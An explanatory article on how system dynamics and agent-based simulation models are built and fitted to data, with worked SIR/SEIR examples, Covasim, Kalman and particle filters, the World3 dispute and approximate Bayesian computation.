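# Scenario projections from system dynamics and agent-based models

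## How the two kinds of model work

System dynamics models and agent-based models are computer simulations of how a population changes over time. Governments use them to estimate the effects of a lockdown, a vaccine campaign or a treatment programme. A system dynamics model tracks totals, such as the number of people now infected and the rate at which others become infected. An agent-based model tracks each person individually, with an age, a home and a set of contacts, and adds up what happens to them. With either kind, the researcher first fits the model by choosing numerical settings that make its output reproduce recent data, then changes some of those settings to represent a policy. The new run is a scenario projection, which describes what would happen under stated conditions rather than forecasting what will happen.

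William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the theory behind system dynamics models of epidemics in 1927, some thirty years before Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at MIT, developed system dynamics as a general method. Agent-based modelling in the social sciences owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed around 1970 that mild preferences about neighbours can produce sharply segregated neighbourhoods. In the 1990s Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built Sugarscape, a simulated society whose members forage for sugar on a grid.

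### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

Forrester began with a puzzle at General Electric, whose household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, laid off half their staff. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, he recalls making columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders, and using the company's hiring rules to work out by hand how many people it would hire the following week. He then used the new inventories and workforce to calculate the week after that. Employment could rise and fall even if incoming orders stayed constant, so the company's decision rules were enough to cause the swings.

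Stocks are quantities that accumulate, such as inventories, employees or the water in a bathtub. Flows are the rates that raise or lower stocks, such as the flow of water through the bathtub's tap and drain. Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, holds that every system consists only of stocks and flows, much as a company's accounts list stocks on the balance sheet and flows in the profit and loss statement.

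A feedback loop exists when a stock influences the flow that changes it. Someone filling a glass watches the water rise and gradually closes the tap as it nears the brim. This is a balancing loop, because the rising water level leads the person to reduce the flow. In a reinforcing loop, growth in the stock leads to more growth, as when more infected people cause more infections.

The combined effect of several feedback loops can be hard to predict by intuition. Forrester once added a perfect, free job-training programme to a model of a city, and unemployment in the model went up. Businesses stopped doing their own training, some of the newly skilled workers could not find skilled jobs and dropped back into the unskilled workforce, and the programme's publicity drew in unemployed people from elsewhere. The evidence that real cities behave this way was anecdotal and came from conversations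 with people who ran such programmes. But the case shows why the method is useful, since the modeller writes down each local rule and the computer calculates their combined effect.

The best-known early projections of this kind covered the whole planet. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), published a year after Forrester's *World Dynamics*, simulated population, industry, pollution and resources under many different assumptions. Some of its runs avoided a collapse, but Sušnik and Mellios (2025) point out in *The historical role of system dynamics modelling* that critics concentrated on only the "standard run".

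### The SIR model and a worked example

The simplest epidemic model has three stocks: S, the people still susceptible; I, those now infected and infectious; and R, those who have recovered (or died) and can no longer catch or pass on the disease. The letter R also stands, confusingly, for the reproduction number, which comes up below. Two flows connect the stocks, infection from S to I and recovery from I to R. With N for the whole population, the equations are

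$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

Each left-hand side is the speed at which a stock changes. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone they met were susceptible, and S/N scales that down as susceptible people become scarce. The recovery rate γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. Epidemiologists usually call this a compartmental model, but *Facilitating Understanding, Modeling and Simulation of Infectious Disease Epidemics* explains that drawing a diagram of stocks and flows amounts to writing equations like these.

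In a population of one million, 100 people are infected at the start, with β = 0.5 a day and γ = 0.2 a day. On the first day they infect about 50 others, and 20 of the original 100 recover, which leaves 130 infected. A computer does the same calculation in much smaller steps, so new cases start infecting others within the day, and the total reaches about 135.

The mean infectious period is 1/γ, or five days. Someone who infects 0.5 people a day for five days infects 2.5 in all. This is R0 = β/γ, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. Early in the epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation simplifies to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Infections therefore grow at a rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day and double every 2.3 days.

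As people leave the susceptible stock, the reproduction number under current conditions, R, falls below R0. In this model R = R0 × S/N. (Many authors also count the effect of policies in R, since what they want to know is whether it stands above or below 1.) Infections peak when R reaches 1, which happens when S/N = 1/R0 = 0.4. By then 60% of the population has caught the disease, but some of those people have already recovered. To find how many have not, Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, use a classic trick that removes time from the problem. Dividing the second equation by the first gives the change in infected people for each change in susceptible people. Writing *s* and *i* for the two shares of the population, and integrating from a start at which almost everyone is susceptible, one gets

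$$i = 1 - s + \frac{\ln s}{R_0}.$$

At *s* = 0.4 this comes to 0.6 − 0.367 = 0.233. Peak prevalence, the largest share infected at one time, is therefore about 23%. In the example, 233,000 people are infected at the peak, on about day 32.

The same formula gives the final size, the share of people who ever catch the disease. The epidemic ends when *i* returns to zero, which requires *s* = e^(−R0(1 − s)). Solving this by trial and error gives *s* = 0.107, so about 89% eventually catch it. The share rises from 60% at the peak to 89% because nearly a quarter of the population is still infectious on the day of the peak. Each of them infects fewer than one other person on average from then on, but the total is large. *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* proves that this excess, called the overshoot, can never exceed 29.8% of the population, and in this example it is about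 29%.

All of these numbers depend on the strong simplifying assumptions that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that immunity lasts, and that an infected person's chance of recovering today does not depend on how long they have been ill. Gog and Hollingsworth recommend a model this simple as a check on complicated ones, not for precise projections. For example, in a detailed model with an R0 of 2.2, distancing cut total infections by 23%, and a 30% cut in transmission has about the same effect in the simple equations.

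A common first refinement is a fourth stock, E, for exposed people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. They become infectious at a rate σ, and the SEIR model replaces the equation for I with two:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \sigma E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I.$$

With an exposed stage, R0 is still β/γ, and infections still turn down when S/N reaches 1/R0, as *The mathematics of multiple lockdowns* notes. The final size is still 89%, since the final-size equation holds with or without a latent period, according to *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe*. The 23% infected at the peak now covers E and I together. The exposed stage does slow the epidemic. With an average of four days in that stage (σ = 0.25), early growth in the example drops from 0.3 to 0.13 a day, and the doubling time rises from 2.3 days to more than five.

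### An agent-based model as an algorithm

An agent-based model does not assume that everyone mixes with everyone, so it needs a population of individual people. In *Synthetic populations for epidemic, demographic and mobility modeling*, Torre, Artigues and colleagues (2026) built such populations for Spain, France and Italy from public census data. For each census tract, their program draws households from the local mix of household types, gives every member an age and a sex, and places the home on a map. It then draws at random whether each person works, studies or does neither, and uses recorded commuting flows to assign workers and pupils to particular buildings. The synthetic population for Spain was within 0.04% of the true total, while the one for France was 2.5% too small. This kind of accuracy concerns who lives where. Modeling how often and how closely people meet takes more data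 and many assumptions.

Kerr, Stuart and colleagues (2021), in *Covasim*, describe an agent-based model of COVID-19 that researchers and health officials in more than a dozen countries have used. In outline, one run goes like this:

1. Create the agents, with ages and households that follow local data.
2. Link each agent to the others in the household, to a number of classmates or co-workers (about 20 by default), and to random people in the wider community.
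3. Infect a few agents.
4. For each day, update everyone's health, apply whatever policies are in force, and then go through the contacts of every infectious agent and settle by a random draw whether the infection passes.
5. Record the day's totals and go on to the next day.

In Covasim, the default chance of infection per day is 5% for a household contact, 1% for a contact at school or work, and 0.5% for one in the community. For each day that a susceptible agent lives with an infectious one, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and infects the susceptible agent if the number is below 0.05. At that constant risk, the housemate has about a one in three chance of catching the disease over eight days, but Covasim also varies the risk with the infected person's viral load. To simulate closing schools, modellers delete the school links or set their risk to zero.

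The draws come from a random-number generator that starts from a number the user supplies, called the seed. The same seed reproduces the same epidemic exactly, while a new seed produces different draws, so researchers repeat the run with many seeds and report how much the results vary. The program can measure R0 by counting how many others each agent infected, whereas in the SIR model the user sets R0 through the ratio β/γ.

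### What the agents add, and what they cost

Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, modeled the same disease both ways to see how much representing individuals changes the results. The system dynamics model used a variant of the SEIR equations in which exposed people can also infect others, with an R0 of about 4.1. The agent-based model had 200 agents with the same average parameters. They tested five contact network structures, each with identical agents and with agents who differed in how often they met others, and ran each of the ten combinations 1,000 times.

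Network structure and individual differences both changed the average results. When contacts are clustered, infectious people keep meeting the same neighbours, so the disease spreads more slowly. When some agents are far more sociable than others, the sociable ones catch the disease early and speed up its initial spread, but they also recover early, so the epidemic ends up smaller.

Chance mattered more for the timing and height of the peak. In a network with a few very well-connected people, and with agents who differed from one another, prevalence peaked on average at 23.9% on day 44, compared with 27.1% on day 48 in the equations. In 95% of single runs, the peak was between 4% and 31.5%. In 6.8% of runs the outbreak died out before it had reached a tenth of the population, which cannot happen in the equations when R0 is above 1. The equations did worse on final size. Their figure of 98%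 was outside the agent-based model's 95% range in seven of the ten combinations.

Chance matters more in a population of 200 than in a city. The results barely changed between 50 and 800 agents, but 800 is still far fewer than a million. In a large epidemic, much of the randomness should average out after the first weeks, while the effects of the network remain.

When models disagree, it can be hard to tell whether the kind of model is responsible. Rahmandad and Sterman recount a dispute over how to respond to a smallpox attack. One team, using equations for a city of 10 million, favoured vaccinating everybody, while two teams with agent-based models, one of which simulated 2,000 people, favoured tracing and vaccinating contacts. When the first team put the parameters from the 2,000-person model into its own equations, it got very similar results and concluded that the parameters explained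 the disagreement.

Simulating individual agents takes more computing time than solving the SIR equations, which takes negligible time whatever the population size. CityCOVID, an agent-based model of the 2.7 million residents of the Chicago area, needs about 100 hours of processor time to simulate 70 days, according to *ABM-UDE* (2026), and a 2024 effort to fit it took more than 32,000 runs. Covasim is much faster, and at the speed Kerr and colleagues report, it simulates 200,000 agents for a year in about ten seconds on a laptop. For larger populations, one agent can represent several people, but this makes counts of rare events such as deaths coarser.

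Agent-based models also need more parameters. The SIR model has two, β and γ. Covasim's defaults include the mean and spread of nine durations, such as the time from first symptoms to hospital, and five risks for each of ten age groups. That makes 68 numbers, not counting those for contacts, tests or policies. Researchers usually take most of them from published studies and fit only a few. Working on such detail also leaves less time for other parts of the problem. When Rahmandad and Sterman let contacts fall as cases rose, the peak in their equation-based model dropped from 27% to 4.4%, a far bigger change than switching to agents had made.

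### Parameters, states, initial conditions and structure

A model's structure, parameters and initial conditions determine a run, apart from random chance. The structure is the set of stocks, flows and rules. Parameters are numbers, such as β, γ or the 5% household risk, that stay fixed during a run unless a scenario changes them. The state is the current value of everything the model tracks, such as S, I and R on day 20 or the health of every agent that day. Initial conditions are the state at the start of the run.

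The example shows why it helps to distinguish them. R falls from 2.5 at the start to about 0.27 at the end because the state changes, while β and γ stay constant. Starting with 1,000 infected people instead of 100 brings the peak forward by nearly eight days but barely changes its height. Structure can matter more than the state or the parameters. If infections in the data grow at 0.3 a day and the infectious period is five days, the SIR model gives an R0 of 2.5, but an SEIR model with a four-day exposed stage gives 5.5.

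### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Fitting works backwards from data to parameters, and three ideas from statistics recur in it. In the SIR example, suppose that γ is known to be 0.2, while β could be either 0.3 or 0.5. After the epidemic, 20 random people take an accurate test for past infection, and 18 test positive. If β was 0.5, 89% of the population caught the disease, and the chance of exactly 18 positives in 20 is about 28%. If β was 0.3, R0 was 1.5, only 58% caught it, and the chance is about 0.2%. The 28% and 0.2% are the likelihoods of the two values of β, meaning the probability of the observed data given each value. They are not the probabilities that each value is right, and they do not add up to 100%.

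Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is how plausible each value was before the survey. Suppose experience with similar viruses gave β = 0.3 a prior probability of 80% and β = 0.5 one of 20%. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to 100% gives the posterior, here about 97% for β = 0.5. The survey data outweigh the prior, though data from a smaller survey might not. A real fit does the same over a continuous range of values, usually for several parameters at once, so its posterior is a distribution over combinations of parameter values.

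When a model consists of equations and the data come from a simple survey, the likelihood (the probability of the data given the model's parameters) is a short formula. For an agent-based model, it is typically too hard to calculate, as *Large Population Models* (2025) notes, because the same parameters can produce the same totals through an enormous number of different chains of infection, and a formula would have to cover them all. Researchers instead run the simulation many times and measure how far the output is from the data. Kerr and colleagues do this with Covasim, and they warn against treating the resulting scores as statistically rigorous likelihoods.

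## Fitting a system dynamics model to data

A system dynamics model built for a real policy question can have dozens of parameters. Researchers measure some directly, take some from published studies, ask experts to estimate others and fit the rest to data. *Prevention of Prescription Opioid Misuse and Projected Overdose Deaths* took the number of Americans misusing prescription opioids in 2002, and the number who started in each year up to 2015, from a national survey. It had no direct measurements of how quickly people moved from one stage of opioid use to the next, or of the death rate at each stage, so it searched for rates that reproduced the survey's yearly count of people at each stage and the yearly number of overdose deaths.

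*Calibration and Validation*, the Millennium Institute's guide to its model of national development, tells modellers not to fit anything they can observe or look up. Soil and water parameters come from the literature, and local experts help set the unit costs of roads and clinics. Fitting is left for quantities nobody can observe, such as how strongly school enrolment responds to better roads. The rule matters because every extra fitted parameter gives the calibration another way to compensate for a mistake elsewhere in the model.

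The estimates that experts give in interviews, workshops or more formal procedures also contain errors. Zhao (2026), in *Modelling Parameter Interdependence in System Dynamics*, points out that errors in different parameters tend to be correlated. In the SIR model, someone who overestimates how long people stay infectious will have to underestimate β to get the same early growth. If a modeller varies each parameter independently to assess a projection's uncertainty, many of the runs will use implausible combinations. Zhao estimated the dependencies from COVID-19 data for many countries and got a different range of projections than with independent parameters.

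### Choosing the data and an error model

The next decision is which data the model should reproduce. Reported cases rise when a country tests more, even if infections do not. Deaths are counted more reliably but lag infections by weeks. Some models use many data series at once, and *Linking Reductions in Alcohol and Birth Control Use Risk Behavior*, a 2026 model of alcohol-exposed pregnancies, uses 32.

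A model's curve rarely passes through every data point, so the researcher needs an error model, a rule for how far the reported numbers are likely to fall from the curve. The most familiar choice, least squares, picks the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. This is equivalent to maximising a likelihood in which the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same spread at every point. Equal spread is a poor assumption for an epidemic. A gap of 30 deaths counts the same whether the curve is at 40 or 1,000 that week, so the weeks around the peak, where gaps tend to be largest, dominate the fit.

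The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that happen independently of one another. Its variance equals its mean, so if the model gives 100 expected deaths in a week, the standard deviation is √100 = 10. Real counts usually vary more than this, because infections come in clusters and hospitals report in batches. The negative binomial distribution has a second number, the dispersion *k*, to allow for the extra variation:

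$$\text{variance} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}.$$

With μ = 100 expected deaths and *k* = 10, the variance is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 and the standard deviation about 33. A smaller *k* means more variation, and a very large one brings back the Poisson. (Some papers report the inverse, so that this example's 10 appears as 0.1.)

The choice of distribution changes how much a single unusual week can affect the fit. If the curve is at 100 deaths, the Poisson makes a count of 130 about 70 times less probable than a count of 100, so the search will bend the curve a long way to get closer to 130. Under the negative binomial with *k* = 10, a count of 130 is still more than half as probable as 100, and the curve can stay where it is. The choice also changes the stated uncertainty. If the curve has the right shape, only its height is unknown, and there are 16 weeks of data with about 100 deaths in each, the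 95% interval for the height is about ±5% under the Poisson and ±16% under the negative binomial. If the counts are as scattered as the negative binomial allows, the Poisson interval is about a third as wide as it should be.

In *Beyond Least Squares*, Li, Rahmandad and Sterman (2025) compared these options by fitting an SEIR model to simulated epidemics. They generated the epidemics from the same model with known parameters, adding noise to both the spread of the disease and its reporting. Least squares gave poor confidence intervals, as did a normal distribution whose spread grows with the expected count and a normal distribution applied to the logarithms of the counts. The negative binomial did well across different kinds of data and noise.

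A method can estimate a parameter well and still give poor intervals. In the appendix to a 2021 version of the study, Li and colleagues show that with very noisy data, the bell curve with growing spread and the negative binomial gave almost the same average contact rate (5.2 and 5.1), and the estimates varied equally from one artificial epidemic to the next. They wrote at the time, in the System Dynamics Society's *For Better Estimation*, that scaling the spread would largely fix least squares. The later paper is less favourable to this approach because of the intervals. The negative binomial can also fail if the search is free to make the dispersion extremely small, because the data then almost drop out of the formula and a model with hardly any cases scores best.

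### Searching for the best values

With data and an error model in place, a computer can score any set of parameter values by running the model and calculating the likelihood. A search program starts from a guess, changes the parameters, keeps the changes that improve the score and stops when it finds no further improvement. System dynamics software often uses a method by Michael Powell, which improves the fit along one direction at a time. The search can get stuck on a set of values that scores better than nearby sets but is not the best overall, so researchers restart it from different points. Li and colleagues allowed up to 40 restarts.

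Large models need more care, because a change that repairs one output can spoil another through the feedback loops. Walker and Wakeland describe an extreme case in *Calibration of Complex System Dynamics Models*. Their model of a fictional company, used to train executives, had 57 inputs and 296 outputs, all of which had to look right to the experienced people who ran the course. They calibrated it by taking out troublesome parts, testing each alone and putting it back. The Millennium Institute does something similar with national data. To fit the agriculture sector, its modellers use historical land and employment figures instead of those the rest of the model would supply, which cuts the feedback loops. They then go through the sectors again, since parameters that work separately may not work together. If an indicator still doesn't fit, they revise the model's structure with local experts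 until it does. Revising the structure is reasonable, but it makes the final match with the past weaker evidence for the model, because the modellers would have kept revising if the match had been bad.

Other parameter values may fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting ones. One way to find them is to fix a single parameter, say R0, at a series of values and refit all the others each time. Plotting the best likelihood for each value of R0 gives a curve called a likelihood profile. By a standard rule, the 95% interval contains the values of R0 at which the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum. The flatter the profile, the wider the interval and the less the data constrain R0.

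Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the usual way to obtain a full posterior. *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference for Models in Epidemiology* (Li, Chadwick and Swallow, 2025) describes its basic form. The computer starts at one set of parameter values, proposes a small random change, and calculates prior times likelihood for both the new and the current values. If the result is higher for the new values, it moves there. If the result is a third as high, it moves there with a probability of one third and otherwise stays put, counting the current values again. After many thousands of steps, the share of steps spent at each set of values approximates its posterior probability. Only the ratio of the two results matters, so there is no need to sum prior times likelihood over all possible parameter values, which is usually impossible. To check that the process has run for long enough, researchers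 start several chains in different places and see whether they end up covering the same range. A common statistic for this is close to 1 when the chains agree, and Li, Rahmandad and Sterman treat values above 1.2 as a sign that the chains need more time. MCMC can be very slow when parameters are strongly correlated, and a variant, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses the slope of the posterior to propose better moves. These methods require a likelihood that can be calculated, so agent-based models generally need likelihood-free methods instead.

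### Errors that build up during a run

So far, the data have affected the model's run only through its parameters. The run is deterministic, so the same parameters and initial conditions always give the same curve. Chance events also affect real epidemics. In the earlier example, 100 people are infected and infections grow at 0.3 a day. If a crowded wedding adds 20 infections on the first day, the true epidemic is about 1,300 infections ahead of the model two weeks later. The model cannot represent the wedding, so if the initial conditions and γ are fixed, a search can match the count on day 14 only by raising β from 0.5 to about 0.513. Two weeks after that, if growth is still exponential, the run is 20% too high because the fit has treated a one-time event as a lasting increase in transmission.

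*Statistical Tools for System Dynamics* (Peterson, 1976) brought the remedy to system dynamics from control engineering. An obvious alternative to a free run is state resetting, in which the modeller restarts the model from the observed value at each data point and scores only its prediction of the next one. A one-off event, such as a wedding, then causes only one bad prediction. But if the data are inaccurate, every restart begins from the wrong value. Peter Senge had tested this method in 1974 on artificial data from a model of a growing market. It recovered the parameters well despite large random disturbances in the system, but failed once he added measurement errors of 10%, and several parameters even came out with the wrong sign.

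A Kalman filter restarts the model from a compromise between its own prediction and the data, and weights each by how reliable it is. The weight on the data is

$$K = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{data}}}.$$

Suppose the model's estimate of the number of infected people is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and a survey's estimate is 1,300 with a standard deviation of 100. Then *K* = 40,000/50,000 = 0.8, and the run continues from 1,000 + 0.8 × 300 = 1,240. The standard deviation of the estimate falls to 89, then grows until the next survey. When Peterson applied a filter of this kind to Senge's problem, the estimates of the listed parameters were within about 3% of their true values. This kind of filter also works with missing data, because the model runs on to the next observation.

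If the model is right, the gaps between its predictions and the observations should look like random noise. A long series of corrections in the same direction is a sign that the model's structure is wrong in some way. A free-running fit can hide this by adjusting the parameters.

The original Kalman filter is exact only for linear models with normally distributed errors, and epidemics are not linear. The extended Kalman filter treats the model as linear over each short step, while the ensemble version estimates the model's variance from the spread of many parallel runs. Both require an observation function, the formula that turns the model's state into the number a health agency reports. Because epidemic studies have chosen this function in different ways, *Analyzing the Effects of Observation Function Selection in Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (Mitchell and Arnold, 2020) examines how the choice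 affects the estimates. Li, Rahmandad and Sterman consider filtering promising, provided that the variances scale with the counts and the disturbances can persist from day to day. But in the noisiest tests of their 2021 version, filtered estimates of the contact rate were spread two to three times as widely as those from the negative binomial alone.

### A particle filter, step by step

A particle filter does without the bell curve and the linear approximation. It needs a stochastic version of the model, in which infections and recoveries happen by chance, as in an agent-based model, although the model still tracks only totals. For one set of parameter values, it works like this:

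1. Create, say, 1,000 copies of the model, called particles, with initial conditions drawn from a plausible range.
2. Run every particle forward to the first data point. Chance makes them drift apart.
3. Give each particle a weight, which is the probability of the reported number given that particle's state, according to the error model.
4. Record the average weight. It estimates the likelihood of this data point.
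5. Draw 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with chances proportional to the weights. Particles far from the data mostly disappear, and those close to it get copied.
6. Go on to the next data point and repeat.

Suppose that a third of the particles imply 80 deaths this week, a third 100 and a third 140, and that the health ministry reports 130. With the negative binomial and *k* = 10, the three groups make up about 14%, 36% and 50% of the new particles. With a Poisson error model, the group at 140 would make up 98%, leaving almost no variety after one week. If that week's report was a fluke, the filter would have few particles in the lower groups from which to recover.

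Multiplying the average weights from all the weeks gives the likelihood of the whole series for those parameter values. The search or the MCMC then repeats the whole calculation, including the 1,000 runs, for each new set of values. This takes little computation for an SEIR model, but *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) notes that standard methods of this sort can be infeasible for large models or in real time.

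Filters correct the model's state only while there are data. They give a projection a better estimate of the present to start from, which can improve forecasts considerably, but the model runs without correction from then on.

### Fitting to cumulative counts

Modellers of new outbreaks have often fitted a deterministic model to cumulative case counts, as a shortcut, instead of to weekly counts. The cumulative curve is smooth and the fit looks excellent. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) tested this practice during the West African Ebola epidemic in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. They used a stochastic model to simulate 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, then fitted the deterministic version of the same model separately to the weekly and cumulative counts.

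Both kinds of data gave roughly the right R0 on average, because early in an outbreak both grow at the same exponential rate. But with cumulative counts, the 99% intervals for R0 contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

Fitting a deterministic model to cumulative case counts understates uncertainty, mainly because errors in a running total are not independent. If clinics report 20 cases too many in week 3, every later total is 20 too high, but the fitting procedure treats each total as independent evidence. Summing also smooths the data, so the fit greatly underestimates the noise in reporting. In addition, a deterministic run leaves out chance in the spread of the disease, so the uncertainty in its projections grows much too slowly with time, even if the modeller switches to weekly counts.

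King and colleagues then used a particle filter to fit a stochastic SEIR model to the weekly Ebola reports from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The intervals for R0 were somewhat wider than those from cumulative counts, and the projection for Sierra Leone was much more uncertain, with a range that widened over time. They also checked whether simulations from the fitted model resembled the reported data. The simulations for Guinea and Liberia did not, since their counts varied far more from week to week than the reported ones, a mismatch that a close fit to cumulative counts would have hidden. The epidemic moved between local hotspots, while the model assumed that everyone in a country mixed with everyone else.

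Their advice is to avoid both cumulative data and deterministic forecasts. The advice on cumulative data is hard to dispute, but the results of Li, Rahmandad and Sterman are more favorable to deterministic models. Their deterministic SEIR model with negative binomial errors gave reasonable intervals for the parameters. An error model that allows for wide variation can account for some of the randomness in transmission while there are data to fit, but it cannot make that randomness compound in the weeks after the data end.

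### World3 and the dispute over judged parameters

As late as 1976, Peterson wrote that system dynamicists usually judged their parameters by examining the model and rerunning it, and seldom by statistics. The most public dispute over this practice concerned the models behind *The Limits to Growth*. In 1973 the Yale economist William Nordhaus published "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", an attack on World2, the model in Forrester's *World Dynamics*. His argument applied equally to World3, the larger model used for *The Limits to Growth*. Nordhaus counted 43 variables in World2 and complained that "not a single relationship or variable" came from actual data or empirical studies. He plotted birth rates against income for several countries next to the curve Forrester had assumed, and the two did not match.

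Forrester and colleagues replied in 1974 that the comparison was wrong. The curve gave the effect of income with food, pollution and crowding held constant, while in the real data all of these changed together. When they ran the whole model, birth rates and income moved in a way that broadly resembled the historical record. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who champions system dynamics, defends the modellers in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). He argues that they used historical data to choose their constants but did no formal fitting, because they wanted to show how such a system tends to behave rather than predict dates.

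The reply answers the point about birth rates, but it answers the general complaint less well, because many different constants could produce a broad resemblance. Sterman, a leading system dynamicist, later called it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data or to do without statistical tools where appropriate.

The modellers published an update in 1992, and *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) found that little had changed. Nordhaus had to work out the equations from the modellers' computer program because their books did not contain them. World3 had about 150 variables and seven revisions, including a cut in the "lifetime" of farmland from 6,000 years to 1,000. In the baseline run, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. In reality it has kept rising. Nordhaus now granted that the original team had made some attempt to fit a few equations, such as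 the one for population, to data. His remaining objections were largely about structure. Many economists held that technological change and market prices would keep scarce resources from slowing growth very much, and changing parameter values cannot add a missing mechanism to a model.

Half a century after the original book, *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) systematically fitted the 2005 version of World3 to eight series of world data, using a computer to vary 35 parameters. The largest relative changes were in how long industrial capital lasts, how long pollution takes to cause harm, and how long it takes to develop land for cities and industry. With the new values, most of the curves peak higher and a few years later. The model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, as it did in the original standard run.

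So the shape of the standard run does not depend on the exact values the modellers chose by judgement in 1972. This answers part of Nordhaus's criticism, but it is weaker evidence about whether a collapse is coming. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), who had earlier compared World3 with data, noted that its non-renewable resources and persistent pollution are hard to check against available figures, unlike its growth components. Those two stocks end growth in the model. Because the data come from a period of growth, parameters that matter mainly during the decline have had little effect on the fit so far, and the data cannot determine their values.

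## Fitting an agent-based model to data

Researchers can write down the likelihood of an agent-based model of an epidemic if records show who caught the disease and when. Each susceptible person's risk of infection on a given day depends on the infectious people around them. The probability of that day's events is the product of the risks for everyone who caught the disease and the chances of escape for everyone who did not. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models* (Mao and Deardon, 2026) applies this formula to the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among British livestock, because the records give each farm's location and infection date.

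Health agencies usually publish only totals. If a town with 1,000 susceptible people reports ten new infections one day, about 2.6 × 10²³ different groups of ten people could be the ones infected, and the probability of the total is a sum over all of these groups. Each group also leads to different risks the next day, because its members have different households and workplaces. Over a month, the sum would have more terms than any computer could list.

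MCMC can avoid the sum by treating the unrecorded infections as extra unknowns and sampling them along with the parameters, but this is slow even for small populations. When Mao and Deardon hid some of the infections in simulated epidemics among 500 individuals, MCMC took about 108 minutes per epidemic, and in 35 of 100 runs the chains had not converged after 100,000 steps each.

Fitting a model without the likelihood is also computationally demanding. *Efficient Bayesian inference for stochastic agent-based models* points out that researchers have to estimate how much the output varies from run to run before they can compare the model with observations, and that step alone can take a lot of computing.

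### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the likelihood with a direct comparison between simulated and real data. Its simplest version works like this:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Run the model once with these values.
3. Reduce the run to a few summary statistics, such as weekly deaths or the date of the peak, and measure how far they are from the same statistics in the real data.
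4. Keep the parameter values if the distance is within a chosen tolerance, and discard them otherwise.
5. Repeat until enough draws remain.

The more often a parameter value produces data like the real data, the more often it survives step 4, so the surviving draws approximate the posterior. In the earlier survey, for example, 18 of 20 people tested positive. Out of 10,000 draws from the prior, about 8,000 have β = 0.3 and 2,000 have β = 0.5. If the computer simulates the survey once for each draw, exactly 18 people test positive in about 16 of the runs with β = 0.3 and 567 of the runs with β = 0.5. Of the surviving draws, 97% have β = 0.5, the same result as from the likelihood formula.

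Only 583 of the 10,000 runs are accepted. A tolerance of 3 accepts any count from 15 upwards, which keeps about 2,740 runs but lowers the share of them with β = 0.5 to 72%. If the tolerance is loose enough to accept every run, the share is 20%, which is the prior.

A strict tolerance rejects most runs, and each run of an agent-based model takes time. *Non-local validated parametrization of an agent-based model of local-scale Taenia solium transmission* models the spread of pork tapeworm in Peruvian villages, and each run takes about 70 seconds. At one minute each, 100,000 runs take 69 days on one processor, and if 1% of them pass, 1,000 draws are left. The runs are independent, so 100 processors could finish them in about 17 hours. But when the tolerance is small, the share of runs that pass is roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power of the number of statistics. With ten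 independent statistics, halving the tolerance cuts that share about a thousandfold.

Using fewer statistics keeps more runs but can lose information. Suppose the only statistic is the share of people who ever catch the disease. In the SIR model, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.1 then fit as well as β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, since R0 is 2.5 either way. The date of the peak distinguishes them, because the slower epidemic peaks on about day 64 and the faster one on about day 32.

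*Calibration verification for stochastic agent-based disease spread models* (Horii, Gould and colleagues, 2024) found in preliminary tests that ABC worked better with running totals of infections than with totals over shorter periods. King and colleagues' warning against cumulative counts does not apply here, because ABC does not treat the totals as independent evidence, and errors accumulate in the simulated totals as they do in the real ones.

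Most large applications use a sequential version of ABC. It starts with a loose tolerance, draws each new batch of parameter values near those that passed in the previous batch, and tightens the tolerance as it goes. Weights correct for later batches not being drawn from the prior. *Coupled epidemiological and wastewater modeling at the urban scale* (Bicker, Tomza and colleagues, 2026) used it to fit four parameters in a model of Munich's 1.5 million residents in the spring of 2020: the strength of transmission, the share of people infected at the start, and the date and size of the drop in transmission that March. This took about 20,000 runs and 500 hours on a computing cluster.

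By the ninth batch, fewer than one run in ten passed. When Bicker and colleagues ran the model again with the accepted parameter values, the new runs were no closer to the data than those from the batches just before. By then the stricter tolerance was mostly selecting runs that matched the data by chance, so they stopped.

ABC can also refit a model as new data arrive. Asher, Lomax and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic calibration with approximate Bayesian computation for a microsimulation of disease spread*, refitted a model of about 800,000 people in Devon every two weeks from March to June 2020, using each posterior as the next prior. The score for their nine-week forecasts, where lower is better, fell from 4,119 after the first fortnight to about 1,300 after each of the last three, and the forecasts became much more certain.

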